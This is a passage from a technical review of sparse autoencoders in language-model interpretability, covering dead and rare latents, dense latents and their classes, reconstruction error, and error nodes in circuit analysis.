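In the TopK version of the SAE, which keeps only the *k* highest scores for each input, a latent can also die because its score never ranks in the top *k*. If *k* is 32, a latent that ranks 40th on every token always outputs zero, even if all its scores are positive. A smaller *k* tends to leave more latents dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that in SAEs with 9,216 latents, trained on embeddings of medical texts, 29% of the latents were dead with a *k* of 64, 14% with 128 and 4% with 256.

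Dead latents were a serious problem in early large SAEs. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million of which were alive. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in an SAE for GPT-2 died. The dead latents wasted computation and made reconstruction substantially worse.

Some latents may die because they aren't needed to represent the data. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data arranged in a cross. Only four latents were active, one for each arm of the cross, and the best possible solution needs no more than four. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), an SAE trained on the internal messages of AI agents had 4,046 dead latents out of 4,096. The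 messages covered only nine tasks, so the 50 remaining latents may have been nearly enough.

### Reviving dead latents

An early remedy, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point in directions the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training the older kinds of SAE they used for comparison, and few latents in those SAEs were dead. New weights alone are not always enough. The SAE in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also learns a firing threshold for each latent. On one language model, its reconstructions collapsed during training, and resetting the thresholds of resampled latents suppressed the collapse.

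For their own SAEs, Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss that makes dead latents predict the reconstruction error. During training, they flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for some time, typically 10 million tokens. For each input they take the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and add up their dictionary directions in proportion to the scores. The result, $\hat e$, is a prediction of the actual error $e$. The full loss is

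$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert_2^2$$

where α is typically 1/32. Dead latents now affect the loss, so training can change them. A latent that moves towards a common kind of error will score higher on inputs with that error, and it may eventually reach the top *k* and rejoin the main reconstruction. The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary direction. With both techniques, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. More recent results are often better. In the medical-text experiment, the auxiliary loss cut dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at *k* = 64. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a similar loss and recorded at most three dead latents out of 16,384.

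The auxiliary loss can fail for the same reason that latents die. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that many dead latents have negative scores. If the auxiliary prediction also sets negative scores to zero, these latents still get no training signal. The paper's solution weakens negative scores instead of setting them to zero, but only in the auxiliary loss. In an artificial test, this gave the latents a training signal where the usual version gave none.

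In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arranged latents in a tree, where a latent can fire only if its parent does. An auxiliary loss can't revive a latent whose parent never fires, so they periodically moved dead latents to parents that fired often or reconstructed their inputs badly. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead constrains the weights to prevent dead latents. It reports almost none, compared with about 20% in standard SAEs with 4,096 latents.

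### Rare latents that look dead

A dead latent outputs zero, so it contains nothing for an analyst to miss. Whatever it might have represented ends up in other latents or in the reconstruction error.

But "dead" only describes a latent's record on a particular sample. If a latent fires on a fraction *p* of tokens, the probability that it stays silent on *n* randomly chosen tokens is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

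Templeton's team and Gao and colleagues both counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a window of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of looking dead by this test, and one that fires once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance. An analyst would need about 300 million tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer latent fire at least once.

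Rare latents are even harder to detect in real text because their firings cluster. A latent for an obscure disease might fire fifty times in one article and nowhere else, so the analyst will see it fire only if the sample includes that article.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that some SAEs seemed to have many dead latents despite an auxiliary loss. These latents did fire occasionally, but far too rarely for the window used to detect dead latents. Whether a latent appears dead also depends on the kind of text used. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) ran 83.5 million tokens of mathematics through an SAE with 131,072 latents, and about 1% of the latents never fired. Some of these could easily be latents that fire on other text, such as cooking recipes.

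Rare latents are probably most common in the largest SAEs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that an SAE first learns the most common features in its training data and that a larger dictionary adds progressively rarer ones. In their experiments, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents reappeared in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. The larger SAEs also had a longer tail of specific latents.

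If they are right, a check for dead latents on 10 million tokens becomes less reliable as SAEs grow, and some of the 22 million latents counted as dead in Templeton's SAE may have been rare rather than dead. This mistake would matter most for latents that represent unusual behaviour, since ordinary text may never trigger them.

### The dispute over dense latents

Dense latents are few, but they make up a noticeable share of an SAE's active latents. Figures from Sun and colleagues imply that about 105 of the 16,384 latents in one SAE were dense. Each of these fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so an analyst who skips them leaves more than ten active latents out of the description of an average token.

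Some latents fire far more often than the 10% threshold. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists several that fire on over 90% of tokens, including one whose label refers to programming symbols and formatting. In the most extreme SAE examined in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), 10% of latents fired that often.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite dictionary directions. Gao and colleagues conjectured that such pairs are optimisation failures. In the 2025 post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith tried to eliminate frequent latents by changing the training loss to penalise them. The post was part of a set of short research notes that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published from a Google DeepMind project, which tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users'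 prompts.

One reader objected that frequent latents might be the basis directions of a subspace the model uses all the time. If so, forcing the SAE to split them into rarer latents could make the latents easier to label but the SAE a less accurate description of the model.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which is the set of all linear combinations of their directions. They then removed the component of each activation that lies in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents.

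The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE learned far more, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training procedure created dense latents regardless of the data, the first SAE should have developed a new set. Longer training didn't remove them from ordinary SAEs either, since their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

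This is good evidence that the cause lies in the activations, but it doesn't show that the language model uses the dense subspace. The control is also imperfect because it matches the number of latents but not how much of the activations lies along their directions.

An earlier workshop version of the work, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The subspace is therefore better evidence about the model than any single dense latent.

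### Why dense latents come in pairs

To measure how closely a latent *i* resembles one half of an opposed pair, Sun and colleagues defined an antipodality score:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Big[\cos\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)},W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)},W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big]$$

The score is the product of two cosine similarities, one between the latents' encoder weights and one between their dictionary directions. For example, similarities of −0.96 and −0.98 give a score of 0.94. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to one, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also had high scores in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

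The pairs arise because SAE latents cannot be negative. Dorrell worked out the best way for an SAE to encode a single quantity that varies between tokens, such as the distance from the start of a sentence. The SAE adds a constant bias to every reconstruction, and its loss penalises large activations. If the quantity is at its minimum on most tokens, the best bias equals that minimum, and one latent covers the remaining tokens. If it is above its minimum on most tokens, the best bias is the median, and the SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below it. Dorrell also proved that a third latent never helps, even if some values form a distant cluster.

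In Dorrell's simplified setting, which assumes an ideal encoder, opposed pairs are the optimum, which counts against the conjecture that they are optimisation failures. But the division into two latents still comes from the SAE rather than the model. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can be negative.

The theory also implies that neither latent in a pair fires on more than half of tokens, so it cannot explain the latents that fire on over 90% of them. Sun and colleagues found a group of frequent latents whose directions align with the SAE's bias. Such a latent might act as an adjustable constant, which would explain why it is almost always on. Nobody seems to have tested this on the latents that fire on over 90% of tokens.

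Whether a latent counts as dense, like whether it counts as dead, depends on the sample. Dorrell describes a latent for French loan words that was sparse on the English web text used to train the SAE but fired widely on French Wikipedia.

### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then tried to find out what dense latents represent. They used automatic tests to sort the dense latents in a public set of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

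| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the right way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder weight lies in ten such directions |
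| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word type predicts firing with an AUROC above 0.75 |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

It makes sense for a model to track position at every token, because a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer. One paragraph-tracking latent did not change when Sun and colleagues added line breaks purely for formatting, so it probably follows the real structure of the text. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs, like the meaningful-word latents, are most common before layer 10.

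Alphabet latents show that a latent may be dense only because the property it represents is general. Layer 25, the last layer, had 114 alphabet latents, but only 21 were dense. A latent for the letter T fired on 16% of tokens, while one mainly for tokens that begin with "br" fired on 0.6%. The two seem to have the same function at different levels of detail.

PCA latents are named after principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. These latents have no obvious meaning, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't remove them. Other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five principal components, so dense latents in general are not just the directions of greatest variation.

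A PCA latent can also mislead an analyst about the other latents. Researchers often identify hierarchies by looking for pairs where one latent fires only when the other does, as a latent for jazz might fire only alongside a latent for music. Cao and colleagues found a PCA latent that fired on 20% of test tokens and that this test identified as the "parent" of many latents with unrelated meanings. They now also require the parent's direction to resemble the child's concept, and the PCA latent did not meet this requirement.

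### Latents that control confidence

Nullspace latents provide the clearest evidence that a dense latent can affect the model's output. At its last step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a logit for every possible next token, and some directions in the stream hardly affect any logit. Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder weight lay in the ten weakest directions. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than 20% of their encoder weight there, but three quarters of those were dense, accounting for 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

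These latents can affect the prediction indirectly, though an analyst would probably dismiss them as noise because the tokens they promote are mostly obscure ones that the model rarely saw in training. Before the final multiplication, Gemma divides the stream vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length. A long component in a weak direction increases this divisor and so shrinks the other components.

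Suppose the part of the vector that determines the logits has length 3 and the nullspace part, at right angles to it, has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Removing the nullspace part reduces the length to 3, so normalisation leaves the remaining part 5/3 times as large as before, and the gaps between logits grow by the same factor. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 2 at first, the removal raises the probability of the more likely token from 88% to 97%, which means the nullspace part had been making the model less confident.

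To test for this mechanism, Sun and colleagues ablated one latent's direction at a time by fixing the stream at a constant value along it. They measured the change in the prediction's entropy, which is high when the prediction is spread over many tokens. Ablating some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than ablating latents in a control group of 50 random ones. Ablating the most influential pair lowered the entropy, as in the example above. When they repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen at its original value, the effect was much smaller, so much of it must have come through the normalisation.

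Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them may carry the signal that marks attention sinks. Earlier work found that signal in these weak directions.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents, which occur in the middle layers, are harder to interpret. They fire on long runs of tokens, and the active member of a pair often switches when the topic changes. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

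Sun and colleagues used another language model to describe what activates one latent in this pair. It produced specific descriptions, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, when given examples from a single text, but vague ones, such as lists of related items, when the examples came from different texts.

They propose that such a pair works like two slots, which the model fills with whatever topics the current text contains. To test this, they gave Gemma passages of at least 400 tokens and recorded which phrases activated each latent. They let the model continue the text normally, then steered it towards each latent in turn. To steer, they removed the pair's direction from the stream and added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown in that passage.

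A second language model judged whether each continuation was more like the phrases for one latent or the other, or whether it was unclear. Sun and colleagues measured how often steering changed the verdict and what share of those changes were in the right direction. That share was 76.5% for one pair and 81.5% for another. Random changes from one topic to the other would be right about half the time.

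They then had the continuations judged against phrases that activated the same latents in other texts. The table shows four of the 11 pairs with the best steering results.

| Layer | Pair | Unclear, phrases from the same text | Unclear, phrases from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7541 and 2009 | 4.3% | 71.1% |
| 13 | 12613 and 7655 | 2.8% | 53.1% |
| 14 | 11575 and 2411 | 4.7% | 79.8% |
| 17 | 10495 and 491 | 5.1% | 66.9% |

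If the latents had fixed, recognisable meanings, phrases from other texts should have worked nearly as well. But a continuation naturally resembles phrases from its own passage more than phrases from elsewhere, whatever the latent means. Running the same comparison on ordinary sparse latents would show how much of the gap this resemblance explains, but Sun and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also acknowledge that the latents might represent something general but too abstract for people to recognise.

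If the slot interpretation is right, no fixed label for such a latent can be correct. For example, an analyst who labeled the layer 12 pair based on the first text would wrongly expect the second to involve casinos.

### What remains unexplained

The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The alphabet and nullspace classes alone could account for up to 60% of those in layer 25, so coverage in the other layers must be lower on average. The tests for membership are also fairly lenient. A latent with a rank correlation of 0.4 with sentence position counts as a position latent, although most of its variation has some other source.

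Even the latents that represent something real may not match the model's features one to one. Many dense latents fire on the same tokens, so the SAE can reconstruct the dense subspace equally well from many different sets of directions. This would explain why individual latents change with the random starting point, and perhaps why Sun and colleagues had trouble separating sentence-tracking latents from paragraph-tracking ones.

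Almost all the interpretive work used one model and one type of SAE, with a single dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer. Opposed pairs also appear in GPT-2, but it is not yet known whether much larger models have the same six classes.

### Designs that make room for dense signals

Sun and colleagues suggest that future SAEs could reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. Two designs from 2026 would represent such subspaces more naturally. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a latent can be positive or negative, so one latent can replace an opposed pair. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* treats each feature as a subspace that may have several dimensions, instead of a single direction. This suits dense signals if the subspace is stable and the individual latents within it are arbitrary, though an analyst would still have to work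 out what the subspace is for.

Penalising frequent latents has a different drawback. If the model uses a signal at every token, a penalty on the SAE can't make that signal rare. The SAE has to either spread the signal over many sparser latents, which is a form of leakage, or leave it in the reconstruction error, where it has no label.

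## The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders

In the equation $x=\hat x+e$, the reconstruction error *e* is whatever the SAE's latents leave out, including any dense signal that a training penalty has forced out of them. Researchers usually report the size of this error, but readers can infer little from it about what the error contains, even when the error is small.

### What a small error can leave out

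Suppose an activation has length 10, and one feature contributes a component of length 1 at right angles to the rest. That feature accounts for 1% of the squared length (1 of 100), so an SAE that misses it but reconstructs everything else perfectly still explains 99%. But a later attention head that reads only the missing direction would receive no signal from the reconstruction.

Averaging over many tokens makes rare features even easier to miss. If a feature makes up a quarter of the squared length on one token in 10,000, it contributes only about 0.0025% of the total, so learning it reduces the training loss by almost nothing. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an example from Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet, the language model it was trained on, could list every London borough when asked, but the SAE had latents for only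 about 60% of them.

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each activation, using some directions often and others very rarely. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequently used.

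This test is hard because it has 32 features for every dimension, and a real model's features are unlikely to be random directions. The percentages may therefore not apply to language models, but the bias toward common features probably does.

### Errors compared with random noise

Researchers can also feed the reconstruction to the model in place of the activation and measure how much its predictions suffer. A common score is the loss recovered,

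$$1-\frac{L_{\hat x}-L_x}{L_0-L_x}$$

where $L_x$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\hat x}$ is the loss with the reconstruction and $L_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Setting a whole layer's activation to zero wrecks the model, so high scores are easy to get. If the three losses are 2, 3 and 13, the SAE recovers 91% of the loss, yet the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by almost two thirds.

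The loss is easier to interpret when compared with that of weaker models. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4, with a TopK SAE inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. That was the effect of a single SAE, and a circuit analysis may need one at every layer.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* that these errors changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small either with their reconstructions or with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. Gurnee measured the change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and is zero if none of them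 changes. Reconstructions also tend to be shorter vectors than the originals, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect, so the larger change came from the direction of the errors.

A random vector may be too easy a comparison. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random error of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.04 along any particular direction the model reads. One commenter on Gurnee's post took the result as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. If dictionary directions match the model's features, a small error in a latent's strength will change something the model uses.

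Later work by Engels and colleagues supports this explanation, finding that the gap disappears when the random error points along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore lie in directions that affect the model, but they are not unusually harmful for their size. The effect of random noise is a poor guide to how much an SAE error of the same length matters.

### Predicting the error from the activation

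Engels and colleagues used linear regressions to measure how well activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 predict the error of public SAEs for those models. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. In their summary figures, a linear map predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Results for individual SAEs ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared norm.

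A linear map can predict a squared length in some cases. Suppose the error consists of two features that the SAE has not learned, which are at right angles and have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present. The squared length is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A probe that multiplies the first feature's strength by 2 and the second's by 3, then adds the results, gives exactly these numbers. We would therefore expect the high scores for the norm if much of the error were a sum of features that the SAE had not learned.

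Uniform shrinkage alone does not explain why the errors were predictable. An SAE that always returned 90% of the activation *x* would leave an error of exactly 0.1*x*, which a linear map predicts perfectly, and the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short. But the predicted errors would then have had a cosine similarity near 1 with the activations, and the actual figure was about 0.5.

Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's errors by multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a fixed number. If an SAE reconstructs a passage badly, switching to a larger one is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

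### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The regression splits the error into a part that a linear map *B* predicts and a part that it does not:

$$e=Bx+n$$

Engels and colleagues measured both parts of the error as they increased the number of latents, keeping the number active on each token about the same. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear part *n* stayed roughly constant while the linear part shrank. They fitted a curve to the total error, and it levelled off at a value higher than the nonlinear part. If the trend continues, some of the linear part will remain however many latents are added. They therefore divided the error into three parts.

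| Part | Linear map predicts it | With more latents | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes | Shrinks | Features that have no latent yet |
| Linear error | Yes | Remains | Dense structure that a few directions cannot capture |
| Nonlinear error | No | Stays about the same | Mostly mistakes made by the SAE |

The last column matters most to someone looking for hidden computation. A feature missing from the SAE is still part of the language model, but we learn nothing new about the model from an SAE mistake such as giving a latent the wrong strength.

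The sources in the table are hypotheses, and the evidence for them is mixed. Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations made from an SAE's reconstructions, so that they knew every feature. They added noise in two places, to imitate dense structure and SAE mistakes. The method's estimates of the two closely tracked the amounts added, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. The method did not work as expected on activations made from random vectors, so it may depend on structure that real activations share with SAE dictionaries. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank a little as the dictionary grew.

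New SAEs trained separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE left 54% and 59% of the variance unexplained, respectively. The latents for the linear part were also about five percentage points easier to interpret. Both differences are in the predicted direction but modest. The second SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, so that part has some structure, although the structure could come from systematic mistakes by the original SAE.

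The encoder may cause some of these mistakes because it scores all the latents with a single matrix multiplication, which can pick the wrong ones when directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the relevant theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. To recover every combination of *k* active features, a purely linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to *k*². A method that searches for the best sparse combination can do this with a number roughly proportional to *k*.

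Engels and colleagues tried a search of this kind while keeping the dictionary fixed. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so the encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error. That error could come from slightly wrong dictionary directions, or from features of the model that are not directions, in which case it would reflect the model and not just the autoencoder.

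The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Training on narrower text

If absent features make up much of the error, an SAE that uses its latents for a narrower range of text should have less error on that text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than general SAEs with similar sparsity, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. Both results would be expected if the new latents represented features absent from the general SAEs.

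The labels of the latents that fired on medical text also changed. The general SAE had latents for the words "often" and "get", while the medical SAE had one for infectious mononucleosis. Part of the improvement may come from the uniform format of the training examples, many of which were exam questions. SAEs trained on one domain presumably do worse on everything else, so an analyst would have to know the relevant domain beforehand.

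An SAE's training text can determine whether a safety-relevant feature gets a latent. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on chat data captured how a chat model refuses requests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs often produce a larger reconstruction error and take more latents to describe. An unusually large error could therefore serve as a warning that an SAE's description of an input is incomplete, even if nobody can interpret the error.

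### Error nodes in circuit diagrams

To learn how a model reaches an answer, an analyst needs to connect latents across layers. Samuel Marks and colleagues published a method for this in 2024, called sparse feature circuits. It places separate SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of every layer. It writes each activation as the sum of its active latents and an error node, so the expanded model computes the same outputs as the original.

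The method then estimates how much each node matters by patching. Suppose a latent has the value 1 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers". Setting it to 2 while the model reads "The teacher", and measuring how far the model shifts from "has" towards "have", gives the latent's effect. A separate run for every node would take too long, so the method uses an approximation:

$$\text{effect}\approx\nabla_a m\cdot(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

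Here *m* is the difference between the logits of the two verbs, and *a* is the node's value. The gradient measures how sensitive *m* is to small changes in *a*. The same calculation applies to error nodes, so the diagram also shows each one's importance.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, use transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. The predictions are imperfect, so these graphs also need error nodes.

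Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a review of such graphs by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It reports that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings, but that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. The review measures this problem with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that leads back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. A score of 0.72, for example, means that 28% leads back to error nodes.

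### Subject and verb in Gemma 2

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, looked more closely at what error nodes do. They studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls" rather than the nearer noun, "assistants". They used sparse feature circuits with a public set of SAEs.

To check whether a circuit *C* accounts for the model's behaviour, the method fixes every node outside the circuit at its average over the dataset. It then computes the circuit's faithfulness:

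$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's preference for the correct verb, $m(C)$ is the preference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every node fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the averages. Removing the residual-stream error nodes damaged faithfulness much more than removing the error nodes for MLP and attention outputs.

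This may be partly because an MLP or attention SAE reconstructs only what a single layer adds, while a residual-stream SAE reconstructs everything added to the stream up to that point. Removing the residual-stream error can therefore remove information from many earlier layers at once.

The team also found that although a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833, some prompts scored far outside the range from 0 to 1. These were mostly prompts where the model had little preference for either verb, which makes the denominator tiny. For example, if $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, $m(M)$ is 0.6 and $m(C)$ is 1.0, faithfulness is 5. When the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts with an $m(M)$ above 4, the average fell to 0.526.

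Even the lower average is typical of few prompts, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. An analyst who saw only the original 0.833 would reasonably have concluded that the circuit explained most of the behaviour.

### What the error nodes contributed

The important error nodes formed a chain through consecutive layers at the last word of the phrase. The team suspected that these nodes held intermediate steps of a multi-layer computation, which an SAE trained on one layer might not capture. The result of that computation would then appear as ordinary latents around layer 18, including one for a plural subject.

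To test this, they removed the residual-stream error nodes at the last word in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored about 25 selected latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, which raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the influence of the error nodes therefore seems to pass through latents that an analyst can see, even if the steps that produce those latents stay hidden.

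The experiment cannot show that the errors hold intermediate steps. Latents for a plural subject nearly give the model the answer, so restoring them might help regardless of what went wrong earlier. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The team considered this less likely, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss a feature as common as verb agreement.

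A commenter objected that if half of the error consists of mistakes by the SAE, restoring the error may help only because it returns the activation to its usual range. Later layers were not trained on bare reconstructions and might fail on them even if the reconstructions contained all the relevant information. Error nodes would then affect the model's output without containing anything of interest.

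One of the researchers found this plausible but pointed to the patching results. Replacing only the error nodes with those from a prompt that needs the other verb form made the model favour that form. An error that only kept activations in their usual range should not push the model towards a particular verb. The commenter agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, though both effects could be present.

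The reply shows that the errors contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but not that the SAEs lack a latent for this. Suppose an SAE has a good latent for plural subjects but sets it to 80% of the correct strength. The other 20% goes into the error, and patching that error into a singular prompt will push the model towards a plural verb. Patching the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would help to distinguish a missing latent from a weak one. The commenter suggested studying the parts separately, but the team had not done so.

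In a separate experiment, the team trained probes to predict from the errors properties such as whether a statement is true. The probes at first did better on the errors than on the full activations, which would have suggested that the SAE had left out useful information. The advantage disappeared when the team trained the probes with a better method. A probe's success on the error is therefore hard to interpret without an equally well-trained probe on the full activation for comparison.

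### Reconstruction quality and behaviour

In the multi-organisation review, transcoders with smaller reconstruction errors generally had higher replacement scores, in both GPT-2 and a small Llama model. But adding a linear path around the latents improved reconstruction while giving lower replacement scores at a given level of error. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this path carries errors forward from earlier layers, which improves the reconstruction measure but not the replacement score.

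Training for better predictions did not solve the problem either. The same review describes fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders to make the model behave more like the original when running on them alone. KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance barely changed, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705.

A model can predict text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE that lowered the loss by 0.20 with 64 active latents, while a standard TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. By the usual formula, the first SAE recovers more than 100% of the loss. It may describe the model less accurately than that figure suggests, because a faithful reconstruction would also have kept the model's mistakes.

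SAEs can also score well without well-trained dictionary directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90, and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. The constraint still leaves room for training, because a unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction. Even so, the small differences suggest that these scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the model's own features.

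Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested the link between reconstruction and behaviour most directly. They took the 16 most active latents on each prompt, kept some and removed the rest, and measured the model's response. They estimated each latent's separate effect from some of these combinations, then checked whether the sum of these effects predicted the response to new combinations.

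They did this with six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B and recorded two kinds of failure. A sign error is a wrong prediction of whether a combination raises or lowers the response. Selection regret is how much worse the predicted best combination is than the best one available. The table shows how each failure correlates with the SAE's unexplained variance on the prompt and with non-additivity, the share of the variation in responses that separate effects fail to predict.

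| Behaviour | Failure | Correlation with unexplained variance | Correlation with non-additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Sign error | −0.080 | 0.269 |
| Copying | Selection regret | 0.011 | 0.220 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Sign error | −0.114 | 0.430 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Selection regret | 0.005 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the right name | Sign error | −0.013 | 0.396 |
| Choosing the right name | Selection regret | 0.028 | 0.199 |

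Better reconstruction did not make the latents' combined effects easier to predict. The correlations with non-additivity are weaker evidence than they look, because non-additivity and both failures measure how badly the same additive predictions do. The near-zero correlations with unexplained variance do not have this problem, but they come from one position in a small model. Ma and colleagues also left the reconstruction error in place throughout, so a large error could not disrupt the model's response. If they had removed it, reconstruction quality would probably have mattered more.

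## Shared and exclusive latents in comparisons of two models

Model diffing is the comparison of two models to find what one has that the other lacks. Usually one is a base model, trained only to predict text, and the other is a fine-tuned version of it, trained further to act as a chatbot, for example. The name comes from the "diff" tools that let programmers review only the changed lines of a program. Auditors who already trust the older model can likewise concentrate on the changes. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of model diffing to an OpenAI team in 2018.

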